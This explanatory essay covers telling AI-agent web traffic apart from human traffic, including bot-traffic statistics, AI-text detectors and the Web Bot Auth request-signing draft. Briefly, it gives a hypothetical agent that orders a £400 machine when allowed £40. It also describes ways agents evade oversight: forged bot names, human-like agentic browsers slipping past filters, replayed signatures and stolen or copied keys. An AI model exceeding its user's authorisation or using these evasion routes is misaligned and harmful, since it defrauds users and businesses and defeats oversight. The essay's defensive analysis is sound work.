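# Telling AI-Agent Traffic Apart from Human Traffic Online: Identifiers, Attestation and the Limits of Detection

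## Why screening AI communication begins with identifying it

Telling AI traffic apart from human traffic means determining whether a person or a piece of software sent a web request or an internet message. Website operators have faced a version of this task for decades, because programs that copy pages, test stolen passwords or hoard stock use the same protocols as people's browsers. Language models have added a second reason to do it. Software built on them can hold a conversation, fill in a form and pay at a checkout, and some proposals for living with dangerous AI would screen its communication. Somebody would inspect a message or request, before or after delivery, and could delay, block or report it. Communication between people would not be screened, so the rule would have no effect until somebody could tell which messages it covered.

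People use the terms in this field loosely, which matters when interpreting statistics. A bot is any automated client on the internet, whether or not a language model controls it. The *Glossary* from Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, counts chatbots, search-engine crawlers and password-testing tools as bots. A crawler is a bot that collects pages in bulk, for a search index or for training a model. A scraper or fetcher takes a few particular pages on demand, for example to answer a question someone has just typed into a chatbot. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the actions, such as browsing, writing messages or buying, to complete a task. A crawler that gathers training data for an AI company is usually not an agent in this sense. AI-mediated communication is a broader term that includes any message between people or organisations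 that an AI system wrote, changed or sent on someone's behalf.

### The case for screening machines and not people

Much of the case for identifying AI communication rests on its potential to persuade. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) listed reasons why a machine might be more persuasive than a person. A model can produce many candidate replies and send the one most likely to work. It does not tire, it has no reputation to protect, and a conversation with it costs little. It can imitate the manner of a doctor or therapist without having their training. They also listed disadvantages, which are that a model has no body or first-hand experience and that people often distrust new technology.

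This argument rests mostly on the properties of the systems, with a few supporting cases. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in Asia in 2014, averaged 23 conversational turns per session in an in-house study, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that a machine had been playing. Neither case shows persuasion beyond human skill, though Cicero's does show that people can bargain with software at length without knowing it. In the extreme case, Burtell and Woodside feared that if systems more persuasive than 99% of people spread without regulation, human beliefs might come to follow those of the machines, or of the few people who administer them.

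Clear identification of AI agents is one of the four responses they considered, along with prohibition, a requirement of truthfulness, and legal remedies. Developers would build tools that recognise their models' output, or hide a signature in it, so that other software could flag it automatically. Identification alone was not expected to achieve much, since a person may be persuaded by a machine even while knowing that it is one. Screening addresses that weakness because it can act before the message arrives, rather than leaving the recipient to resist a labelled message.

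Proposals on AI-safety forums for handling very persuasive systems go further, but they cover communication inside an AI company. Only designated staff would talk to a newly trained model, a weaker model would reword its output before anyone read it, and the company would strictly limit the number of messages per hour. One such proposal is based on the assumption that neither people nor software can easily spot manipulation in the text itself. If that is right, a screener must judge a message by its source rather than wait for it to look manipulative. This is easy inside the company, where everyone knows which party to the conversation is the machine, but a screener on the open internet has to find that out first.

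Agents raise concerns beyond persuasion because they also act, and it is often unclear on whose authority. HUMAN Security, which sells bot and fraud detection, reports in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) that 8.8% of agent traffic across its customers in 2025 went to account pages, 5% to login flows and 2.3% to checkout pages. An agent that browses a shop quickly and then buys something may be working for a customer or a thief, and the clicks are the same in either case. The firm's researchers also examined publicly exposed installations of OpenClaw, an agent program, and found some faking referrals from social media and others probing web applications for hidden directories at high speed.

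Coordinated posting is another problem. Burtell and Woodside pointed to astroturfing, in which a sponsor pays many people to post the same opinion so that it seems popular, and observed that automation could supply large numbers of impersonators far more cheaply. Each post may be harmless when read alone. The deception lies in the posts' common origin, which a reader can discover only by learning who or what sent them.

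Screening everyone would remove the need to sort AI senders from human ones, but it raises old objections. Strangers would read people's private messages. A power to hold back messages because they persuade too well would also apply to politicians, preachers and campaigners, and Burtell and Woodside take it as given that elections depend on persuasion. Screening everyone would also be expensive, mainly because of the work of reading messages for content, holding them back and hearing appeals. Sorting is a smaller obstacle, since HUMAN Security analysed more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025. There is also a reason to treat AI and human senders differently besides saving effort. Burtell and Woodside note that people have had thousands of years to learn how other people mislead them, and have built law, social norms and markets in response, but have no comparable experience with AI systems.

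The exemption still has weaknesses. A machine that passes for a person escapes screening, and the stricter the screening, the more it gains by passing. The exemption also protects less privacy than it seems to, because anyone who reads the agent's half of a conversation with a person will learn much of what the person said. Messages that a person and a model wrote together are harder still. Finally, the exemption depends on the assumption that people persuaded by a machine won't spread its persuasion to others. The forum proposal states explicitly that a machine may persuade Alice, but that Alice will not then be able to persuade Bob by the same means. If she can, the machine's argument spreads as exempt human speech.

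### What a receiver can learn about a sender

Evidence about a sender comes from three places. The first is the sender's own declaration. On the web, this is the user-agent string, a line of text in which the client gives its name, such as GPTBot or ClaudeBot. The string is easy to forge. HUMAN Security compared declared names with behaviour and network infrastructure, and found that a significant portion of the requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from somewhere else. Many sites exempt recognised AI crawlers from their limits, which gave the impostors a reason to use those names.

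A sender may instead provide an attestation, a statement about the sender that the receiver can check cryptographically, such as which operator runs an agent or that a real person is behind a request.

Where there is neither a declaration nor an attestation, the receiver has to rely on detection, inferring from behaviour or text what the sender probably is. Cloudflare gives a request a bot score from 1 to 99, and its *Bot classes* lists scores below 30 as likely automated. Newer tools look at more than a single request. Cloudflare's Precursor, described in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*, monitors a visitor's whole session. Much of the web has no defence of this kind. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports a bot-mitigation product on about 19% of 29.9 million live business domains in September 2026. On most of those, the product was reCAPTCHA,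 which asks visitors to show they are not robots.

Declaration and attestation both need the sender's cooperation. An operator who wants an agent to escape screening will omit them, and the agent's traffic will then carry no proof of what sent it, just like traffic from a person who never obtained a credential. Screening therefore has to rely on detection in the cases where the sender is trying to evade it.

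Most attestation rests on public-key signatures. The signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key *sk*, which stays secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message *m*, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and sends both. The receiver runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which accepts only if that private key produced that signature for that exact message. If even one character of *m* changes, the check fails, and with a sound scheme nobody can feasibly forge a signature from the public key alone. A valid signature shows only that someone or something with access to the private key signed the message. To link the key to a name, the receiver needs a trusted directory or certificate. The signature also doesn't show whether a person or a program started the signing, whether the key was stolen, or when the message was sent.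 Practical schemes therefore include an expiry time in the signed data to stop an eavesdropper from resending an old message.

Detection yields a probability, and whoever acts on it will make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human item flagged as machine-made, and a miss is a machine-made item let through. A test that flags 90 of 100 machine-made messages and 2 of 100 human ones has a sensitivity (the share of machine-made items flagged) of 90% and a false positive rate (the share of human items flagged) of 2%. With a given detector, raising the sensitivity also raises the false positive rate. If Cloudflare raised its cutoff from 30 to 50, it would catch more bots but also count more people as bots. Under selective screening, a miss lets an agent's message go unexamined, and a false positive subjects a person to an inspection from which the rule exempted them. The number of people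 affected would depend on the mix of traffic as well as on the test.

### How much of the traffic is automated, and how little of it is agents

The best-known figure for bot traffic comes from Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Bots sent 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026, as Shrivastava (2026) reported in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had passed people for the first time in the internet's history, but it is doubtful that this was the first time. Thales, a French security company, dates the crossover to 2023, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. Cloudflare's own figures for 2025, as reported by Search Engine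 Journal, show that human page requests began that year seven percentage points behind those of non-AI bots.

The 57.5% figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) states this restriction, but many headlines dropped it. Bots make up a minority of requests when every kind is counted, including images and scripts. TechnologyChecker, working from the same Cloudflare data, put bots at 34.8% of all requests in June 2026 and at 35.5% for July to September, up from 30.1% a year earlier. Their share of all requests is probably lower than their share of HTML requests because a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts with each page, while many bots fetch only the HTML.

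Neither number measures people or their attention. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) repeats Prince's example that someone shopping for a camera might visit five websites, while an agent with the same task might visit 5,000. The page count also excludes email and phone calls, where much of the persuasion that worries advocates of screening would take place. The bot share varies by country, too. In June, TechnologyChecker found that it was 76.6% in Singapore, a hub for data centres, and 11.8% in Mexico.

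These figures are also hard to use for judging detectors, because a detector produced them. Cloudflare counts a request as a bot's when its score falls below 30, so the published share changes when the scoring does. This may have happened in late September 2026. The bot share of all requests averaged 35.2% up to 23 September and 39.6% from the 24th to the end of the month, and the jump came on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker attributed it to a change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated, since traffic in unrelated countries seldom shifts on the same day.

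Agents make up a very small part of this traffic. In December 2025, HUMAN Security classed 74% of AI-driven traffic as training crawlers, 24% as scrapers and 1.7% as agents. The firm's most quoted statistic is that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, but that is a rise of about eighty times from almost nothing. The 1.7% is also a share of AI-driven traffic, not of all traffic. Search Engine Journal reports that AI bots other than Google's main crawler made an average of 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025. If HUMAN Security's proportion held there too, agents made about 7 of every 10,000 page requests at the end of that year. HUMAN Security and Cloudflare have different customers and define their categories differently, so this estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best.

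Agent traffic has grown since. Rzeczpospolita's *Maszyny zdominowały internet. Agentowa rewolucja AI zaśmieca sieć* reports Cloudflare's figure of over 1,700% growth in the past year. Even if all of that growth came on top of the late-2025 level, agents would account for little more than 1% of page requests. Weiss and colleagues nonetheless describe passing the 50% mark as a threshold for "agent traffic", a phrase that covers search crawlers and uptime monitors as well as the software that screening is meant to catch.

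The small numbers are also biased, because they include only the agents that someone recognised. HUMAN Security identifies operators partly by the names they declare, and acknowledges that those names are unreliable. Osmonbekov notes that agentic browsers, in which a model controls an ordinary browsing window, often behave enough like people to get past conventional filters. Those that do are counted as human.

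## Deciding what counts as AI traffic

A rule that screens AI communication and exempts human communication needs to define AI communication. The definition should distinguish three things: who composed the content, who operated the client (the browser, app or script that sent it), and who authorised the act. "Anything an AI sends" conflates them. When someone types an email and presses send, one person does all three. In the five cases below, they are split between different parties.

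| Case | Who composed the content? | Who operated the client? | Who authorised the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter translated by AI | A person chose the ideas, software the words | A person | The same person |
| An email drafted by AI and sent by a person | Software, at the person's request | A person | The same person |
| A person's own words posted by an agent | A person | An agent | The same person |
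| An agent shopping in its user's logged-in browser | An agent, though it writes little beyond searches and forms | An agent | The user, within some limit |
| An agent acting on nobody's instruction | An agent | An agent | Nobody |

The question of who composed the translated letter can have two answers, the person who wrote the original or the machine that translated it. Where the translation happens also matters. Machine-made text crosses the network if the writer translates the letter before sending it, but only the writer's own words cross if the recipient's browser translates it on arrival. The recipient reads the same English either way.

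*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, separates authorisation into who runs an agent, who asked it to act, what they allowed, and whether the present request stays within those limits. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a kettle for up to £40 and it orders a £400 coffee machine. The software and browser are the same, but the traffic has moved from the fourth case to something close to the fifth. The shop may not notice, because an agent working in the user's own browser can present the same cookies, account identity and device signals as the user. A valid login is evidence of account control but does not prove that a human performed the action (Loosemore, 2026). It would help if the agent carried a record of the user's permission that the shop could check.

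In the fifth case, somebody still started the software or pays for the computer it runs on, but nobody asked for this particular act.

### An academic definition, and the cases it leaves out

Communication researchers were already calling some of this "AI-mediated communication" before ChatGPT existed. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent works on a communicator's behalf "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve some goal. The definition covers autocorrect, predictive text, grammar correction and Gmail's suggested replies, as well as a bot that a candidate for office uses to talk to more voters than one person could. The paper describes several ways these systems vary, including magnitude (from correcting a spelling to writing a wholly new message) and autonomy (from offering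 three replies to choose from to holding the conversation itself).

The definition also excludes assistants such as Siri and Alexa, because they do not represent another person. Algorithms that rank a news feed are excluded too.

Read literally, the definition covers only the first two of the five cases. It excludes the third because an agent that posts a person's words unchanged has not modified, augmented or generated anything. It excludes the fourth because shopping on a website is not communication between people, and the fifth because an agent acting on nobody's instruction has no communicator behind it. The wider use of the term, which includes messages that software merely sends, covers the third case but not the fifth. These gaps were not a fault in a research agenda about how people write to and judge one another, but a screening law with the same wording would regulate spellcheckers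 and miss the autonomous agents that most worry advocates of screening.

### How much writing AI already touches

The reach of any rule based on composition depends on how much ordinary writing has passed through a language model. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated this for four kinds of document without judging any single one. Their method treats a collection of text as a mixture,

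P(*x*) = (1 − α) · P_human(*x*) + α · P_AI(*x*),

where P_human and P_AI describe how often people and models produce a sentence *x* with given features. The researchers learn the two distributions from texts of known origin and then find the α that best fits the whole collection. That α is the estimated share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially modified.

For complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, α reached 17.7% by August 2024. It was 23.8% for corporate press releases distributed through Newswire, about 16.5% for those distributed through PRNewswire, and 13.7% for United Nations press releases. For LinkedIn job postings, where the data end in October 2023, α was only 3–4% overall but about 14% among small firms founded after 2015.

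Liang and colleagues suggest reading these figures as a lower bound, since the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited or that imitates human writing well. But for the kind of text they tested, the method overestimated the AI share. When they mixed human and AI complaints in known proportions, the estimate was roughly two percentage points too high, so an estimate of 17.7% corresponds to a true share nearer 16%. On either figure, a model had written or revised about a sixth of the text in those complaints two years ago.

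They also saw growth level off by late 2023, but on the web it has continued. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public web archive. They ran two detectors and corrected the results for false positives and false negatives, using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. They estimated that about 24% of pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9–24.4%). The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. The estimate was 27.5% in the least-connected tier of the web, which consisted mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and 11.6% in the most central tier.

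The 24% is not directly comparable with the figures from Liang and colleagues, who counted sentences. Visokay and colleagues counted pages, and a long page with some AI-edited text counts as one whole page.

The share may be higher in science. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts it above half for biomedical publications. It also cites a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used a model to help them write, and an estimate of 57% for 2025, based on words that models overuse. As an example of such overuse, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text.

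Estimates from word frequencies assume we know how people would write today without language models. Hancock and colleagues warned that Gmail's relentlessly positive suggestions might change the language even of people who never use them. If people have picked up the models' vocabulary, these methods count some unassisted writing as AI-assisted. None of the samples contains private email or chat, which a screening regime would also cover. The consumer complaints come closest, because individuals write them about their own affairs.

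### Measuring how much of a text AI changed

Much of this assistance is editing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi et al., 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to work on the user's own text. A yes-or-no label suits such text badly. A reader could in principle separate paragraphs written by a person from those written by a model, but when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, every sentence has two authors.

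Thai and colleagues, some of whom work at Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, therefore trained a model to estimate an amount. They took human texts from before 2022 and had language models edit them under 303 different instructions, from fixing mistakes to rewriting. For each pair they calculated the change between the original *x* and the edited version *y* as

Δ(*x*, *y*) = 1 − similarity(*x*, *y*),

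measuring similarity either between the whole texts or between their phrases. EditLens learned to predict Δ from *y* alone, since a receiver seldom has the original. Its score rises with the amount of polishing, where an earlier Pangram detector almost always returned something close to 0 or 1.

A single score still doesn't show what kind of editing took place. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split it into scope *Q*, the share of words that the AI changed, and intensity *M*, the average size of those changes, with the total *S* = *QM*. A letter in which AI lightly altered 80% of the words (*Q* = 0.8, *M* = 0.25) and one in which it replaced a fifth of them outright (*Q* = 0.2, *M* = 1) both score 0.2. MixDetect estimates word by word, and given a random edited word and a random unedited one, it ranks the edited word higher 88.5% of the time. The total rose when a model edited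 a text further, fell when a person edited AI text, and barely changed when one person edited another's writing.

Both tools measure changes in wording, which are an imperfect guide to whose message a text conveys, especially when AI deletes words. MixDetect doesn't label deleted words because no text remains to label, and EditLens's phrase-based measure counts a text that AI has only shortened as unchanged. An assistant could greatly change the meaning of a doctor's letter by cutting every caveat, yet barely raise the score.

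*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) instead treats who created a text and who edited it as separate questions. That gives four classes: human text, human text that a model polished, AI text that someone disguised as human, and plain AI text. A screening rule should treat the two mixed classes differently, though both might fall in the middle of a scale of editing.

A regime that used a scale would also need a cutoff. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* divides the scores of one version of EditLens at 0.16 and 0.63 and labels everything in between as edited. Those cutoffs may work well for sorting test data, but the regime would still have to decide how much help a person may accept before a letter is no longer theirs.

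### A broad and a narrow definition

A broad definition would cover anything that AI composed, changed or sent. It would include all five cases, among them the one that matters most for safety, the agent acting on nobody's instruction. It would also include a large amount of ordinary correspondence, so a screener would inspect an immigrant's translated letter to a landlord and an email whose author accepted a suggested ending. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI assistance in complaints from areas with fewer graduates than in those from areas with more (19.9% against 17.4%), so screeners would inspect a larger share of the complaints from places where people may most need help writing them.

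The narrow definition covers only messages and requests that an agent sent, regardless of who wrote them. It excludes the translated letter and the AI-drafted email. It includes a person's own words when an agent posts them, which seems perverse if the worry is machine persuasion, since no machine chose the words. Its larger weakness is that it excludes AI text sent by a person. Burtell and Woodside argued for identifying machines because of what models can do with words, and a persuasive email is equally persuasive whoever sends it. A company could comply with a rule based on this definition by paying someone to approve a thousand drafts a day without reading them.

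Public services already receive AI-assisted material this way. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began to file them. He classes the published cases of this kind as people, campaigns and professionals using AI, not as autonomous agents. A narrow rule that covered only submissions made by agents would miss most of that material.

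A compromise would exempt editing and cover only text that AI wrote outright. Some scientific conferences have tried this with peer review, allowing reviewers to use language models to polish reviews they wrote themselves, while others ban the models entirely. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish reviews from 2017 or earlier, then ran the results through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Each classed about 3% of the polished reviews as fully AI-written, so reviewers who had followed the permissive rule would be wrongly accused. Under a total ban, the detectors would miss violations, because Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human and GPTZero 10.5%. The two figures differ partly because the products use different definitions of how much polishing a text can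 have and still count as human.

The compromise is also hard for a well-meaning writer to follow. Saha and colleagues found that models asked only to polish a review sometimes added new criticisms, especially when the reviewer attached the paper or set a generous word limit. In another test, a model expanded reviewers' key points, which averaged 163 words, into reviews averaging 679 words. Pangram classified 92.6% of the harder examples as fully AI, even though a person had made the judgements.

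No single definition of AI traffic suits both purposes of screening. Screening for persuasion depends on who composed the message, while screening purchases, logins and other acts depends on who operated the client and on whose authority. Separate, narrower rules would at least avoid putting an AI-translated letter through a check designed for runaway software. The rule on messages would still need a limit on AI help.

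### Request, session, message or account

A regime must also specify the unit it labels. The smallest unit on the web is the request, such as a call for a page or a submitted form. One request carries little evidence, so a detector that classifies each request alone will make more mistakes, but each mistake affects only one request. Permission is also easiest to check at this level, since an agent may stay within its limits on one request and exceed them on the next.

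A detector can analyze timing and movement across a session, the series of requests a visitor makes between arriving at a site and leaving it. But people and agents can share a session. A user might sign in, let an agent fill the basket, and then take over to pay. Labeling that whole session as human exempts the agent's clicks from screening, while labeling it as AI screens the user's clicks too.

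For text, the natural unit is the message, but messages vary in length and detectors often read long ones in pieces. In 2026 the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) based on the fraction of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues caution against applying their 3% error rate to those decisions. The reviews in their study averaged about 350 words and mostly fit in a single passage, whereas a paper has many passages, so a few flagged by mistake would not have pushed it over the rejection threshold.

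An account provides still more evidence, and the result depends heavily on how the regime combines it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human messages, and someone sends 100. If the errors are independent and a single flag is enough to mark the account, the chance of wrongly marking it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the rule requires flags on more than half the messages, the chance is practically zero. But the errors may not be independent. Saha and colleagues point out that one author's style might trigger the detector repeatedly. In the extreme case, 1% of people would have every message flagged, and collecting more of their writing would make the wrong label appear better supported.

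The majority rule also lets more agents through. An agent that writes 40 of an account's 100 messages would stay below the threshold, and all 40 would go out unscreened. Marking the account at the first flag would probably catch the agent, but the owner's 60 messages would then be screened too.

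## Having agents sign their requests

A website avoids much of this guesswork when agents identify themselves in a way it can check. The main proposal is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under which automated clients sign their web requests. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core technical standards, is developing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 2026 version. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

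### Why the older signals prove little

Impostors can forge the user-agent string, as HUMAN Security found. Some sites also use the string to decide which version of a page to send, so an agent that runs on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may have to identify itself as Chromium to get pages that display properly.

A site can also check whether a request came from an IP address that the operator has published as its own. Addresses are harder to fake because the site sends its reply to the address given, so an impostor elsewhere would never receive the page. But many operators rent computers from a cloud platform, which owns the addresses and publishes them under its own name. Meunier and Major point out that little connects an address to the tenant using it. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from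 its previous use.

The robots.txt file, in which a site lists the pages that named bots may fetch, does not identify who is making a request. It relies on the names that bots give themselves, so a bot can avoid a ban by changing its name. Compliance is also voluntary. Amazon used the file to turn away two OpenAI bots, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the bots could ignore it.

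An operator could agree on a password with each website. This works between a few partners, but an agent that might visit any site would need a separate arrangement with every one.

### How the protocol works

Web Bot Auth replaces those separate arrangements with public-key signatures. The operator generates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, then publishes *pk* in a directory, a small file that lists the operator's current public keys. The directory is at the same path on every operator's domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so a website can find it without having dealt with the operator before. The website fetches the file over an encrypted connection, and the domain's certificate confirms that the file came from that domain.

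Suppose an operator at agent.example runs a shopping agent, and the agent wants to look at a kettle on shop.example. Its request might look like this, with the key's label and the signature shortened:

```
GET /kettles/12 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000; expires=1790000300;
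    keyid="k7Qx..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB4t...==:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET` and `Host` | An ordinary request for one page on shop.example |
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where the operator publishes its keys |
| The list in brackets | The parts that the signature covers: the method (`GET`), the shop's domain, the page's path and the operator's domain |
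| `created` and `expires` | Times in seconds since the start of 1970; this signature dates from 14:13:20 UTC on 21 September 2026 and lasts five minutes |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, which tells the shop which key in the directory to use |
| `tag` | A label showing that the signature follows Web Bot Auth |
| `Signature` | The signature σ itself |

To produce σ, the agent's software writes the covered parts and the other settings out as a short text *b*, in a fixed format:

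```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /kettles/12
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": (everything after sig1= in Signature-Input)
```

It then computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *b*). The shop rebuilds *b* from the request that arrived, fetches *pk* from the directory unless it has a recent copy, and runs Verify(*pk*, *b*, σ). If someone changes the path to `/kettles/13` or alters the expiry time, the shop's version of *b* will differ from the agent's and the check will fail.

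The check can also be inconclusive, for instance when the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such a request as unverified rather than invalid. Otherwise, a fault at one operator would make all its agents' requests look forged.

The shop also has to remember which directory each key came from. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key in his own directory and send the shop one honest request so that it stores the key. He could then sign a second request with the same key but name OpenAI's domain in it. If the shop looked up keys by their hash alone, it would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI, which would have no way of noticing. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the directory's address and the key as a pair.

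### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The operator's name is only as informative as the domain. Domains are cheap, so an operator with a bad record can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol doesn't try to stop this because it is meant to help honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

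The signature does not show that a language model is acting either. The draft's definition of an agent includes any program that can send signed web requests, and one of its examples is curl, a command-line download tool much older than today's language models. A price-checking script and an agent deciding what to buy can produce the same kind of signature. A definition of AI traffic has to separate who operated the client, who composed the content and who authorised the act, and a signature gives evidence only about the first. A screening rule could treat signed requests as declared automation, but it would need other information to separate agents from crawlers.

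Some agents use a remote browser run by another company, and both companies may sign the request. The browser company's signature can cover the agent's, which shows the website that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent's operator gave the browser any authority. The draft leaves delegation to a separate specification and advises against tying a key to an individual, because websites could then track that person. A site that wants to know who instructed the agent needs another credential.

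### Replayed requests and stolen keys

The signature on the kettle request covers more than the draft requires. The draft lets an agent sign only the website's domain, the agent's own directory address and the settings. Anyone who copies such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. For example, a signature copied from a request for the shop's returns policy would pass the check on an order for forty coffee machines. Encryption keeps ordinary eavesdroppers from copying the signature, but the request may pass through intermediaries that decrypt it, or end up in a log.

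Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and encourage agents to sign the method and path as well. Even then, someone could repeat the kettle request within its five-minute lifetime. To prevent that, a site can ask for a nonce, a value that is valid only once, but it must then keep a record of used values across all its servers.

None of these options covers the body of a request, which carries a submitted form, a posted message or the details of an order. To protect the body, an agent has to add a hash of it and sign the hash. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and hashing every body would burden all clients. That is sensible for crawlers, but the body would matter most to anyone screening messages or purchases, and an agent can follow the standard without signing it.

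A stolen private key is more serious, since the thief can sign new requests. The protocol has no way to revoke a key. The operator can delete the key from the directory, but each website will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires. The draft's sample directory allows copies to last 86,400 seconds, so a thief could keep using the key for a full day after it is deleted. Sites must also keep their stored keys when a directory is unreachable, which protects honest agents during an outage but might give more time to a thief who could knock the directory offline.

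### Who decides which operators to trust

The draft leaves each website to decide which operators it trusts. Few sites can investigate hundreds of operators, so many will rely on somebody else's list. Cloudflare keeps separate lists of verified bots and signed agents, and operators apply for either through a form, as Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, a verified bot or agent must identify itself securely, behave as its operator claims and commit no abuse. Cloudflare recommends that most sites let verified bots and agents in. So many sites use Cloudflare's network that an operator it rejects could lose access to many of them at once.

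Critics object that this makes one company a gatekeeper. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a blog post that argues for independent agents, calls the arrangement a moat because Cloudflare checks the signatures, sets the policy and supplies the traffic statistics. Operators must also meet minimum traffic volumes, and Agent Community reports that Cloudflare removes entries when their traffic drops off and restores them when it returns. A new operator could therefore need to be on the list to get the traffic that would qualify it. Agent Community concedes that the vetting has value because it keeps the verified label trustworthy for the businesses that pay for it.

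The best reply is that the protocol does not depend on Cloudflare, since any website can fetch a directory and verify a signature on its own. Cloudflare has also proposed an open format for registries, which are lists of the addresses where operators publish their keys. It compares them to lists of IP addresses, which anyone can write and any site can import. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that a site can use several registries at once.

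This answers the technical part of the criticism better than the commercial part. Anyone can publish a registry, but it helps an operator only if websites use it, and a busy site has good reason to keep the default list from its network company. The problem would get worse if a screening regime used such a list to decide which agents are acceptable, because a private company's admission rules would then have something like the force of law.

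Engineers raised other doubts at a November meeting of the IETF. Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define the problem and the use cases first, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Campbell suggested an alternative that would use fewer resources, in which the client proves its identity with a certificate during connection setup. Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could copy an operator's public key into their own directory and pose as that operator. The September 2026 draft reduces that risk by requiring every signature to cover the address of the signer's directory. It also lets a directory include proof that its host holds the matching private keys, but does not require it.

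Rescorla has since written a competing draft on anonymous bot authentication. The IETF (2026) gave his draft and the signing draft 40 minutes each in its July agenda for the group.

### Adoption by the end of 2026

Cloudflare's first signed agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, according to Plushcap's summary of *The age of agents*. Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for other companies' agents, compares its signature to a passport, although the signature identifies only a key and an address, not the holder. Amazon wants customers of AgentCore, its cloud service that also provides browsers for agents, to sign with their own keys so that websites can tell one customer's agent from another's.

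Payment companies have adopted the protocol too. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use it to help merchants recognise approved shopping agents (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*). American Express also plans to use it. Cloudflare (2025) lists Microsoft, Shopify and Worldpay among the companies that have given feedback on the protocol's use in commerce.

By November 2026 Cloudflare's directory had passed 800 entries and was receiving around 50 applications a week, Biometric Update reports. If Cloudflare accepted every application, the directory would double in about four months. But the directory includes ordinary bots as well as agents, and Cloudflare prefers Web Bot Auth but accepts other means of identification, so not all 800 entries are agents that sign their requests. A count of operators also doesn't show what share of agent traffic is signed, which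 anyone running a screening regime would need to know. Getting listed may become harder, because Cloudflare plans to require evidence that operators act against abusive users.

The standard is unfinished. The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, and that version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it, as Meunier and Major note on its cover page. It is unclear whether the group's discussions around the November 2026 meeting, IETF 127, changed anything of substance. Software already in use lags behind the draft in places. Some agents still send the operator's address in an older format, which websites are allowed to accept but new signers are not allowed to use.

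### Amazon's block on Meta's Muse

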